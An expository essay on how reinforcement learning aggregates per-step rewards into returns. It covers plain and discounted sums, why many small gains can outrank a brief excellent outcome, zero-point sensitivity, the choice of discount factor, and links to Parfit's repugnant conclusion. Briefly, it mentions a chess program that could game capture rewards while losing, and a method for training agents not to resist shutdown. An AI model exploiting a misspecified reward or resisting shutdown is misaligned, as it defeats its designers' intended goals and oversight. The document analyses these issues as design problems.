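# Adding up per-step reward over long trajectories: when many small gains outrank a few excellent outcomes

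## Per-step reward, return, and two meanings of a dominated choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and takes an action, then receives a number, the reward, and observes the new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook that sets out this formalism, gives the example of an agent controlling a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the robot's battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot,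 and the reward for that step is −3.

A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from the start of a task to its end. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training uses a single number for each trajectory, called the return, to determine which way to adjust the policy. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards. If a robot gets a reward of 2 for finding two cans, then 0 for finding none, then −3 for running its battery flat, its return is −1.

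More often the sum is discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward on the first step, R₂ is the reward on the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 the return is again the plain sum, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. One reason to discount is that any γ below 1 keeps the total finite in a task with no natural end, as long as the rewards are bounded. Without discounting, a reward of 1 per step would add up to infinity. Because the environment and the policy usually involve chance, the agent's objective is the expected return, which is the average over possible trajectories weighted by their probabilities.

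Sutton and Barto treat the end of a task as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero. A run that receives a reward of 1 three times and then stops therefore has the reward sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, .... This convention doesn't change the total, but it makes explicit that an agent that finishes gets zero per step from then on, instead of whatever it would have got by carrying on. Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many algorithms for learning from demonstrations implicitly assign this zero reward to the end state.

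The usual justification for adding up rewards is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, compare its standing in the field to that of the Church–Turing thesis in the theory of computation, as a commitment that most researchers start from without arguing for it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that it holds for exactly those preferences that satisfy five axioms. Even where it holds, it implies only that some suitable reward exists, not that the reward a particular engineer wrote down is suitable.

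Abel and Ho (2026) make a related point in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because rewards get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that they express, and they express none until someone has settled how to combine them. The same list of per-step rewards can therefore represent quite different goals under different aggregation rules, which are ways of turning the list into one value.

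### Route A and Route B

Suppose an agent can take only one of two routes. Route A gives a reward of 1 on every step for as long as it runs. Route B gives a reward of 100 on one step and then ends. The 1 represents a piece of mildly useful work, and the 100 represents the thing the designer built the agent for.

If Route A lasts n steps, its plain sum is n, while Route B's is always 100, so the sum ranks Route A higher from 101 steps onwards. This is a small-gains ranking, in which a long enough run of small rewards outranks a given shorter run of excellent ones. It is not a malfunction, since an agent that takes a thousand-step Route A earns ten times Route B's return.

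Sutton and Barto describe a similar case in chess, where captures are the small gains and a win is the excellent outcome. They advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, and not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might find a way to keep making them even if it loses the game. This advice is easy to follow in chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

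### Dominated by whose standard?

Someone who watches the agent follow Route A for a thousand steps may want to call its choice dominated, meaning that a clearly better option was available. The word "dominated" can have two quite different meanings here.

In one sense, a dominated choice is one that was bad by the agent's own rewards. More precisely, one reward sequence pointwise dominates another if its reward is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more, counting steps after the end as zero. An agent that took the dominated sequence would have given up reward on at least one step without gaining any on the others.

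A sum with positive weights never selects such a sequence when the better one is available, and the proof is short. Let the sequence x dominate the sequence y, with x strictly better at step s. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be the weights on the steps, all of them positive: every weight is 1 for the plain sum, and the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on for the discounted one. The difference between the two returns is

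w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + w₃(x₃ − y₃) + …

No term is negative and the term for step s is positive, so x has the higher return. The same argument holds when rewards are random, with the expected reward at each step in place of the reward, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

There are a couple of edge cases. At γ = 0 every weight after the first is zero, and a dominated sequence can then tie with the one that dominates it, though it can't beat it. The other trouble comes from endless tasks without discounting. The sequences 2, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … both add up to infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives nothing usable. Bowling and colleagues get around this by comparing the totals after n steps, and they rank one policy at least as high as another if its total is at least as high for every n from some point on. By that test the sequence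 that starts with 2 is permanently ahead by 1, and the result survives. (The proof is about what the sum ranks highest. Whether training actually finds it is another matter, and Abel and colleagues quote the textbook's own reminder that trying to maximise a quantity doesn't mean reaching the maximum.)

At the fork, Route B gives 99 more reward than Route A on step 1, and Route A gives 1 more than Route B on every later step of Route A. By this definition, neither route dominates the other unless Route A lasts only one step. In that case Route B dominates, and the sum also ranks it first. So it is false that adding up rewards drives an agent into choices that are bad by its own rewards. If something is wrong with Route A, comparing the agent's rewards step by step doesn't reveal it.

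Calling Route A dominated can also mean that it is worse than Route B on the intended ranking, the order in which the designer would place whole trajectories. Bowling and colleagues give the designer a separate stream of observations and define the designer's preferences over that stream. The stream may include things the agent never observes, and the designer can prefer Route B because of them.

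One can also test a reward against the intended ranking. A reward function and a discount factor together rank all trajectories from a given start from highest return to lowest. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares that ranking with a person's, pair by pair. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete reversal.

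They illustrate how the reward ranks options with a driving example. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Many people would rather stay parked than take that gamble. If their ranking otherwise matches the reward's, the two agree on five of the six pairs, and the reward scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For a designer who prefers Route B to a thousand steps of Route A, there is only one pair. The plain sum reverses the designer's preference, so its score is −1.

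Some evidence suggests that designers often can't see such reversals by reading the reward function. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between reward functions. Access to the score raised their rate of picking ones that produced good policies by 41%, compared with having the reward functions alone. The sample was small, but the result fits the arithmetic of the fork, where "1 per step" looks negligible beside "100" and the reader can't tell from either number how many steps there will be.

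The dispute about long runs of small gains is therefore entirely about the intended ranking. This is harder to settle than a dispute about pointwise dominance, because the designer's ranking can itself be questioned, and because a mismatch between that ranking and the return could have several causes. The 100 for Route B may have been too low, or the 1 for a step of Route A too high. It's also possible that the numbers were fine and adding them was the mistake.

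### When length and quality pull apart

This problem doesn't arise in much of reinforcement learning. Suppose every run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and each step gives a reward of 100 in the excellent state and 1 elsewhere. If the agent can enter the excellent state at once and stay, then staying there dominates every alternative pointwise, and the sum ranks it first. Even if the agent must first travel for d steps at zero reward, its total is 100 × (1,000 − d), which is more than the 1,000 it would get by staying put for any d below 990.

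The conflict comes back when excellence won't last, and small changes to the fork show what it depends on.

| What the agent does | Rewards | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Route A for 1,000 steps | 1 on every step | 1,000 |
| Takes Route B, which ends | 100 once | 100 |
| Takes Route B, then idles to step 1,000 | 100 once, then 0 on 999 steps | 100 |
| Takes Route B, then collects small gains | 100 once, then 1 on 999 steps | 1,099 |
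| Enters the excellent state and holds it | 100 on every step | 100,000 |

The return is the same whether the task ends after the agent collects the 100 or the agent then idles for zero reward, because the end of a task counts as an endless run of zeros. Making all runs equally long therefore doesn't solve the problem if the excellent outcome lasts only one step. If the agent can collect the 100 and then go back to earning 1 per step, that combined route dominates Route A. The puzzle arises only if the excellent outcome is brief and the agent must give up the small gains to get it.

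That loss usually arises because the agent's own choices decide when the run stops. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, contains about the simplest possible example, with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the run. In one variant every reward is +1, so staying to the end dominates leaving early. In the other every reward is −1, so leaving dominates. The sign of the reward determines the better choice because all steps within a variant have the same reward and only their number matters. In Routes A and B, the steps also differ in quality. In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz locates the trouble with summing in cases like these, where a decision affects how many stages are still to come.

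The sign of the reward doesn't matter when the agent can't influence how long a run lasts. Adding the same positive constant to every reward raises the return of every 1,000-step run by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. If runs differ in length, it raises the returns of longer runs more. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) kept all rewards negative for an aircraft-landing task, where the end of a run generally means success, so that the agent had no incentive to prolong the run. For two fixed-length tasks it used positive rewards, a choice the paper calls arbitrary.

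Longer runs sometimes should earn more. Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing task gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the number of steps is the measure of success. Robot training still uses this kind of reward. *HuMBLE* (2026), on locomotion, includes a constant positive survival reward at every step to discourage runs from ending prematurely. Sutton and Barto's maze example does the opposite, with a reward of −1 per step until the robot escapes, so a quicker escape dominates a slower one. In all these tasks, a run's length indicates its quality, so the sum alone ranks runs correctly.

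Whether an excellent outcome is brief can depend on how the designer describes the task. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents that learn to reach a goal configuration. If only first contact with the goal counts, the agent arrives as fast as possible and has no incentive to slow down or stay. The paper therefore requires several consecutive matches with the goal, so that passing through it briefly earns no reward. That works for a robot that can stand still at its target, but a courier robot has nothing to hold once it has delivered a parcel. If the designer also gives the courier a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the road, it faces the choice between Route A and Route B.

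## Undiscounted sums: how many small gains are enough

A short calculation gives the length at which the courier does better by staying on the road. Let each minor step earn ε, a small positive reward, and let the excellent outcome earn R once and end the run. After n minor steps the plain sum is nε, which exceeds R as soon as

n > R/ε.

Route A earns ε = 1 per step and the excellent outcome earns R = 100, so the two routes tie at 100 steps and Route A wins from step 101. If Route A earned only 0.01 per step, it would need more than 10,000 steps to win. If the agent can hold the excellent outcome for m steps, earning R each time, the small gains still win once n exceeds mR/ε. For example, 1,001 steps at 1 earn more than ten steps at 100.

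The result rests on the Archimedean property of the real numbers. Alexander (2020) states it as a lemma in *The Archimedean trap*: for any positive number r and any number y, some whole number n makes nr greater than y. An aggregation rule is Archimedean if enough repetitions of any positive reward exceed any given larger reward. The plain sum is Archimedean, but taking the maximum is not, even when rewards are real numbers, since the maximum of a thousand 1s is still 1.

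A designer who wants Route B to rank higher can raise R. This works if the designer knows the longest possible run. With a limit of 1,000 steps, Route A can earn at most 1,000, so a reward of 1,001 for Route B is enough. Without a limit, no finite R is large enough. The time limit is therefore effectively part of the reward design, and an engineer who later extends it to 10,000 steps can reverse the ranking without changing any rewards.

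Alexander gives an example in which a large finite reward fails in this way. An agent can press a red button, which always earns 1, or a blue button, which earns a reward only on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th press and so on, and otherwise earns nothing. Alexander stipulates that each blue reward is infinitely valuable, so the agent should keep pressing blue. Suppose the designer approximates infinity with 1,000,000. After the reward on press 1,048,576, the agent needs another 1,048,576 blue presses to earn the next 1,000,000. The same number of red presses would earn more, 1,048,576, and the later waits for a blue reward are even longer.

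The designer could make the payouts grow with the waits, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the correct action into the reward, which is possible only because the example is so simple. That objection seems right, but Alexander also draws a much bigger conclusion, that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not produce artificial general intelligence. That conclusion assumes that a generally intelligent system must receive rewards that represent such tasks exactly. A system could presumably understand the two buttons even if its own training used finite rewards. And if a designer really does value a blue payout at a million red ones, switching to red is the correct choice.

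### The long, barely tolerable life

In 2024 Wolfgang Schwarz raised a more familiar version of the problem in *Aggregating utility across time*. One advantage of adding up utility stage by stage, an approach he describes as popular in AI, is that it gives some weight to pleasures along the way. A chess player may care about more than winning, and might enjoy a novel position on move 23 or surprising an opponent on move 38.

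Schwarz then considers a choice between a short, happy life and a very long one that is barely tolerable throughout. The sum favours the long life if it is long enough, but he objects that it's surely not irrational to prefer the short one. He only has to show that a reasonable person could prefer the short life, even if it isn't better, because the sum rules that preference out once the long life passes R/ε stages.

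A defender of the sum can reply that anyone who prefers the short life has put the wrong numbers on the stages of the long one. Perhaps a barely tolerable day should count for zero, or slightly less. This does rescue the preference, but it has a cost. If such a day is worth zero or less, then one more of them never improves a life, even a life that contains only a handful. Someone might well want a few extra tolerable days and still refuse to trade a happy life for any number of them, however large. No fixed number for a tolerable day gives both answers under a plain sum. (Schwarz's own proposal is to assign utility to the whole sequence without splitting it into stages. He considers averaging too, and rejects it for other reasons.)

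He also finds the same trouble in a setting that has nothing to do with pleasure or reward, which helps to show where it comes from. Someone will flip a fair coin tonight. If it lands heads, you die soon after waking. If it lands tails, you live a long life, but you never find out how the coin landed and you keep whatever confidence in heads you woke up with. Call that confidence x, and measure the error of a belief by its squared distance from the truth. Heads gives an error of (1 − x)² at one stage. Tails gives an error of x² at each of n stages. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, minimising the expected total error means minimising

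(1 − x)² + nx²,

and the minimum is at x = 1/(n + 1). With 99 stages after tails, you should wake up 99% confident that a fair coin landed tails. Schwarz calls this clearly wrong. Nothing about the coin favours tails, but the tails outcome contains more stages, and a sum counts every one of them.

### The position of zero

The defender's reply about tolerable days depended on where zero lies on the scale. The zero point is the reward at which one more step leaves the return unchanged, which under a plain sum is 0. The designer can ignore the zero point when every run has the same length. When lengths vary, adding c to every reward changes the return of an n-step run from G to G + nc, so a positive c favours longer runs and a negative c shorter ones.

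Schwarz compares a long life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a short life of one stage worth 10. The long life has the higher sum, 11 to 10. He then subtracts 2 from every stage, which puts the short life ahead, 8 to −11. Much smaller subtractions also reverse the ranking, as the rows between his two cases show.

| Added to every stage | Eleven stages, originally 1 each | One stage, originally 10 | Ranked first |
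|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | Long life |
| −0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | Tie |
| −1 | 0 | 9 | Short life |
| −2 | −11 | 8 | Short life |

In general, a run with return G₁ and length n₁ ties with a shorter run with return G₂ and length n₂ when the constant added to every reward is c = −(G₁ − G₂)/(n₁ − n₂). For 1,000 steps of Route A against one step of Route B, this is −900/999, or about −0.9. Subtracting 1 from every reward puts Route B first however long Route A lasts, because each step of Route A then earns zero reward. Designers sometimes deliberately apply a penalty like this at each step.

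This sensitivity is awkward because decision theorists usually treat the zero of a utility scale as arbitrary. On the standard view, multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding any constant doesn't change what they represent, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. Multiplying is harmless here too, because it leaves the ratio R/ε unchanged. But adding a constant changes how many small gains it takes to outweigh a large one, and whether any number of them can.

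Suppose a designer asks people to rate each step of a task from 1 to 5 and uses the ratings as rewards. Ten steps rated 2 then have a return of 20, and a single step rated 5 has a return of 5. If the designer first subtracts 3 to centre the scale on zero, the returns become −10 and 2. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but subtracting 3 changes how a poor step compares with having finished, because every reward after the end of a run counts as zero. On the 1-to-5 scale, even the worst possible step counts as better than having finished. Few designers who pick that scale intend this, and they can't see it from the ratings alone.

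Counting zero reward for the steps after the end can also be misleading. A courier that has delivered its parcel can fetch another, but if the run stops at delivery, the return includes nothing for the time saved. Part of Route A's advantage may come from this omission.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, isolated the effect of the reward's zero point in trained agents. In the method they studied, a second network, the discriminator, gives each action a score D between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles an expert's. Researchers commonly turn D into a reward with either −log(1 − D) or log(D). Both formulas increase with D, so they rank actions in the same order, but the first is always positive and the second is always negative.

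As a control, the team fixed D at 0.5, so every step earned the same reward, about +0.69 with the first formula and −0.69 with the second. Neither reward then carried any information about the task, which was to reach a goal square in an otherwise empty grid. Reaching the goal ended the run. Agents with the positive reward reached it in none of the recorded test runs, and agents with the negative reward reached it in all of them. The two conditions differed only in the sign of the reward, though the experiment was small, with three training runs per condition.

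The zero matters only when the agent has to compare runs of different lengths, so one option is to avoid that comparison. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) describes agents trained in small gridworlds to do as well as they can given each trajectory length and to choose randomly between lengths. The method is meant to produce agents that don't resist being shut down, and it avoids setting any exchange rate between length and quality. It wouldn't satisfy a designer who wants Route B, though, because an agent with no preference between a one-step run and a thousand-step run will pick Route B only some of the time.

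### Why bending the total doesn't help

Another natural response is that the thousandth small gain should count for less than the first. Economists often model diminishing value with a utility function that rises ever more slowly, and one could apply such a function to the return. With a square root, a thousand steps of Route A score about 31.6 and Route B scores 10, so the ratio between them falls from ten to about three. But Route A still overtakes Route B at step 101, because √101 is greater than √100.

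The same holds for any strictly increasing function u. By definition, u(G₁) is greater than u(G₂) exactly when G₁ is greater than G₂, so u can change the gaps between returns but not their order. This is true even when u has an upper limit. With u(G) = 1 − e^(−G/100), no return scores above 1, but 101 steps of Route A still score 0.636, against 0.632 for Route B.

Uncertainty can change which route an agent prefers. Suppose Route A has a 50% chance of running for 250 steps and a 50% chance of breaking down before it earns anything. Its expected return is 125, so an agent that maximises expected return prefers it to Route B's certain 100. An agent that maximises the expected square root of the return compares about 7.9 for Route A with 10 for Route B and takes Route B. This agent is risk-averse, meaning that it will give up some expected return for more certainty. An agent that uses the ceiling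 function above also takes Route B, because the 50% chance of breakdown limits Route A's expected score to 0.5 however long it might run. Both agents are averse to uncertainty about the total, so they prefer Route A again if its 250 steps are guaranteed.

Applying a function to each reward before adding is a different operation and can change the order. If f is the function, Route A wins when n exceeds f(R)/f(ε). Taking the square root makes the problem worse, because it turns 100 into 10 and leaves 1 unchanged, so Route A wins from step 11. Squaring each reward postpones the crossover to step 10,001. As long as f(ε) is positive, some number of small gains will always be enough. The only way to prevent this is to make f(ε) zero or negative, which amounts to moving the zero point.

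*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) transforms individual rewards in this way for a related reason. A language model's answer may receive separate rewards for several qualities, and according to the paper, many slightly positive rewards in a plain sum can hide one that is critically low. The transformation therefore makes improvements count for more where a reward is unacceptably low and for less where it is already satisfactory. That is sensible if the problem is one terrible score among many decent ones. For Routes A and B, the exceptional reward is the high one, so a transformation that plays down high rewards would help Route A.

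### The link to Parfit's repugnant conclusion

The same arithmetic appears in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In 1984, Derek Parfit named its best-known result "the repugnant conclusion". In the formulation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion*, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. This follows most directly from the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total quantity of whatever makes life worth living. As an earlier edition of the entry explains, a large enough gain in quantity can then make up for any loss in quality.

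*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) states the conclusion more abstractly. For any number of people at one positive welfare level, there is a better population at any lower positive level. If we replace people with steps and welfare with reward, this is again the condition n > mR/ε.

Only a few texts connect the two subjects. Schwarz borrows the word "repugnant" to describe how the sum ranks the long, barely tolerable life. His case is the closer match because it adds up the stages of one life, much as a return adds up the rewards from the steps of one trajectory. Roff (2020) starts from the moral theory in *Expected Utilitarianism*, arguing that reinforcement learning follows the same logic as hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. She writes that if the designer's reward counts the quantity of each person's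 good but ignores its quality, the optimal policy would look like Parfit's conclusion.

Roff's comparison is about adding up welfare across people, so it applies only to systems whose reward measures many people's welfare. Most rewards don't measure anyone's welfare. The can-collecting robot, for example, gets a reward of 1 for each can, so any repugnance in its behaviour has to come from adding up rewards across steps.

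Alexander draws on John Stuart Mill, who held that people who know two pleasures well may refuse to give up the better one for any quantity of the other. If Mill is right, pleasures don't have the Archimedean property, and no sum of real numbers can represent their value. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) tries to escape his own conclusion in a similar way, by defending a strong form of what he calls lexical superiority, on which some goods outrank any amount of certain lesser ones. A designer who wouldn't trade Route B for any number of Route A's steps ranks outcomes this way. If Route A can run indefinitely, no positive reward for its steps will reproduce that ranking under a plain sum.

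The comparison with population ethics is weakest at the zero point. A life barely worth living is by definition slightly better than neutral, but a reward of 0.01 need not mean that a step is better than neutral. The reward may be positive only because the designer rated steps on a scale that starts above zero, in which case the designer never judged that a long run of such steps was worth having.

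## Discounting: a limit on small gains and a penalty on late excellence

A discount factor below 1 puts a ceiling on what Route A can earn, and it does so without moving the zero point. A reward of ε on every step for ever has the return

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

To see why, call the sum S. Multiplying every term by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − ε, and therefore S = ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 the total is 20ε, and adding more steps cannot raise it above that. The discounted sum is therefore not an Archimedean rule at a fixed γ below 1.

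The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) says that an agent neglects rewards far beyond it. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but rewards after the first 100 steps still carry about 37% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen fraction of the weight. At γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps to include all but 1%.

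If Route B pays R immediately, an endless Route A beats it only when ε/(1 − γ) exceeds R, which means

γ > 1 − ε/R.

To win under discounting, Route A needs an effective horizon longer than R/ε, the same number of steps it had to exceed under the plain sum. With ε = 1 and R = 100, γ must be above 0.99.

| γ | Limit on Route A's return | Route A passes Route B's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | Never |
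| 0.99 | 100, approached but not reached | Never |
| 0.991 | About 111 | At step 255 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | At step 106 |
| 1 | None | At step 101 |

The result is very sensitive to γ near the threshold. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless payment by more than 10%. With that change, Route A goes from never overtaking Route B to overtaking it at step 255. Pitis also notes that a discount factor depends on the length of a time step. For a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of ten seconds. At a hundred actions a second, the same γ gives a horizon of one second.

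An excellent outcome that lasts k steps, earning R on each, has a return of R(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Route A's return has the same denominator, so an endless Route A wins when

γᵏ > 1 − ε/R.

Against ten steps at 100, Route A wins only if γ exceeds about 0.999. The effective horizon is then about 995 steps, close to the 1,000 steps Route A needs to tie under a plain sum.

### When the excellent outcome comes late

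So far the excellent outcome has started at once. Now suppose Route B requires the agent to travel for T steps at zero reward before it earns R. The discount reduces R to γᵀR, so Route B beats an endless Route A only if

γᵀ(1 − γ)R > ε.

Raising γ increases γᵀ, so the late reward keeps more of its value, but it also decreases 1 − γ, so more of the small gains count. Take T = 100, R = 200 and ε = 1. At γ = 0.9, Route B is worth about 0.005 and Route A is worth 10. At γ = 0.99, Route B is worth 73 and Route A 100, and at γ = 0.999, Route B is worth 181 and Route A 1,000. Route A is worth more in all three cases, at γ = 0.9 because Route B's reward has almost vanished, and at γ = 0.999 because a thousand steps' worth of small gains count.

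Route B does best at an intermediate value, γ = T/(T + 1), which maximizes γᵀ(1 − γ) and gives an effective horizon one step longer than the delay. Even at this γ, R must be more than (T + 1)(1 + 1/T)ᵀ times ε, or roughly 2.72T times ε for long delays.

| Delay in steps | Best γ for Route B | R must exceed ε by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 28.5 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 273 |
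| 1,000 | 0.999 | 2,720 |

With a delay of 100 steps, then, Route B can rank first only if R is more than about 273 times ε, whatever the discount factor. With the original rewards of 100 and 1 and a delay of ten steps, Route B ranks first when γ is between about 0.716 and 0.989. With a delay of 37 steps or more, no value of γ puts it first.

Discounting can also create a misranking that the plain sum doesn't have. Suppose Route A lasts only 150 steps and Route B still gives a reward of 200 after 100 steps. Route B ranks first under the plain sum, 200 to 150, but Route A ranks first at γ = 0.99, 78 to 73. In this case, lowering γ to guard against long runs of small gains would cause the misranking it was meant to prevent.

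The results so far assume that the excellent outcome is brief. If the agent instead reaches an excellent state after T steps and earns R on every step from then on, the factor 1/(1 − γ) appears in both routes' returns and cancels, so Route B wins whenever γᵀ exceeds ε/R. With a delay of 100 steps and the original rewards, any γ above about 0.955 is enough, and raising γ only helps. A designer therefore needs to know how long good outcomes last, as well as how late they arrive, to decide whether to raise or lower γ. If the excellent state lasts exactly as long as the journey to it, and γ is set well, R needs to be only a little over 4 times ε for a journey of any length, compared with 273 times ε for a brief outcome after a 100-step journey.

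A discount factor removes the small-gains ranking only by giving less weight to later rewards, and it discounts large rewards at the same rate as Route A's small ones. At γ = 0.95 an agent prefers 21 now to 1 per step for ever, and it also prefers 2,100 now to 100 per step for ever, although the second choice gives up an endless run of excellent steps. For a long task the designer has to raise γ, and once γ exceeds 1 − ε/R the small-gains ranking returns. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

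Language model training often has no small gains for discounting to limit. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), many setups give a single reward at the end, such as a score for correctness, and nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) uses this arrangement for agents on long tasks, with a final reward of 0 or 1. In these setups, a lower γ would only penalize late rewards, making a correct long answer worth less than a correct short one.

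Sometimes the designer wants to penalize late success. *GEM* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. A quick success is better than a slow one in this game, and lower values of γ led to fewer turns and pushed the model towards binary search, which takes about 5.6 turns.

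The penalty is more of a problem when taking longer improves the result. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that, for problems with a deterministic verifier, when γ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy puts correctness first and favors shorter answers only among equally correct strategies. But γ may need to be very close to 1. Suppose a model can answer in 500 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or take 2,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. If each token counts as a step, γ = 0.999 makes the shorter answer worth about 0.36 and the longer one about 0.12. The longer answer is worth more only when γ is above roughly 0.9997.

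### What γ stands for

Whether discounting gives a good reason to choose Route B depends on what γ represents. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish inherent discounting, which is part of the problem, from artificial discounting, which someone adds to make the problem easier to solve.

One inherent source is the chance that something outside the agent's control ends the run, such as an engine failure or a person switching off the robot. If that chance is 1 − γ after every step, the discounted return equals the expected plain sum. With a 5% chance of shutdown per step, an "endless" Route A lasts 20 steps on average, so its expected total reward is 20. The penalty on delay is then accurate, because a 100-step journey to Route B's reward succeeds only about 0.6% of the time. If the real chance of shutdown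 is one in a million per step, γ = 0.95 gives the wrong value for both routes. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a constant γ can be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the agent's state or action, as it would for a courier choosing between a quiet road and a dangerous one.

Another inherent source is time preference, a willingness to accept less in order to have it sooner. Economists usually mean this by a discount factor. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the idea to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived exponential discounting from impatience and from stationarity, the property that preferences depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates. Rawat writes that people in reinforcement learning often treat γ as a tuning parameter instead. Many common values of γ would be strange as preferences. For the robot that acts ten times a second,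 γ = 0.99 would mean that its designer values a parcel delivered ten seconds later at about 37% as much.

There are sound technical reasons for artificial discounting. Many algorithms start with a guess about how valuable each state is and improve it by repeated updates. With γ below 1, each exact update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, which guarantees that the estimates converge to the same answer from any starting guess. A lower γ also reduces the random variation in some of the estimates used for training, but increases their bias. An engineer might therefore lower γ to stabilise training and unintentionally change which route the agent prefers.

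*Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses γ as a tuning parameter in this way. Its method combines evidence from several attempts at a task, and γ controls how strongly distant evidence counts. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success rates were between 95.31% and 96.09% with γ at 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, and 93.36% with no discounting. Each rate is an average of only three training runs, so the difference of a few points is modest evidence that discounting helps. It also measures only how well training worked, so it doesn't show whether a designer should care less about later outcomes.

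Lowering γ to get Route B conflicts with the usual technical standard for choosing γ. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, there is a critical discount factor above which some policy remains optimal all the way up to 1. They treat the different policies that a lower γ can produce as suboptimal. For the fork with an endless Route A, the critical value is 0.99 and the policy is to take Route A. By this standard, an agent that takes Route B at γ = 0.95, as the designer wants, has made an approximation error that a higher γ would correct.

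*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* notes that exponential discounting doesn't match the measured preferences of humans and animals. Hyperbolic discounting uses weights that fall more slowly: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so Route A's total eventually exceeds any fixed reward, though it would need about 1.5 × 10⁴³ steps to pass 100. The main drawback is inconsistency. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts, the economist Robert Strotz showed that when discount rates vary over time, a plan that is optimal today may stop looking optimal tomorrow, even without new information. For the same reason, an agent can't consistently start with a low γ and raise it as the task goes on, according to *General Discounting versus Average Reward*.

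### Discount factors that depend on the state

Pitis proposes letting the discount factor depend on the state and the action instead of on the clock. The argument starts with an agent that walks along a cliff for ever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility of 50 to staying on the high path for ever, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low one. Routes that switch paths also have utilities:

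| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| High path, jump to middle at once, then to low | 70 |
| The same, after one extra step on the high path | 60 |
| Middle path, jump to low at once | 80 |
| The same, after one extra step on the middle path | 70 |

None of these preferences looks irrational, but no fixed γ fits them all if the rewards depend only on the agent's path and its action. The utilities in the table require a reward of 60 − 70γ for each step along the high path and 70 − 80γ for each step along the middle path. At γ = 0.9 these rewards are −3 and −2, so staying forever is worth −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle one. Pitis's utilities were 50 and 0, so even the order is wrong. Changing γ doesn't help, because the value of staying forever is the step reward divided by 1 − γ, which is always exactly 10 lower for the high path than for the middle one.

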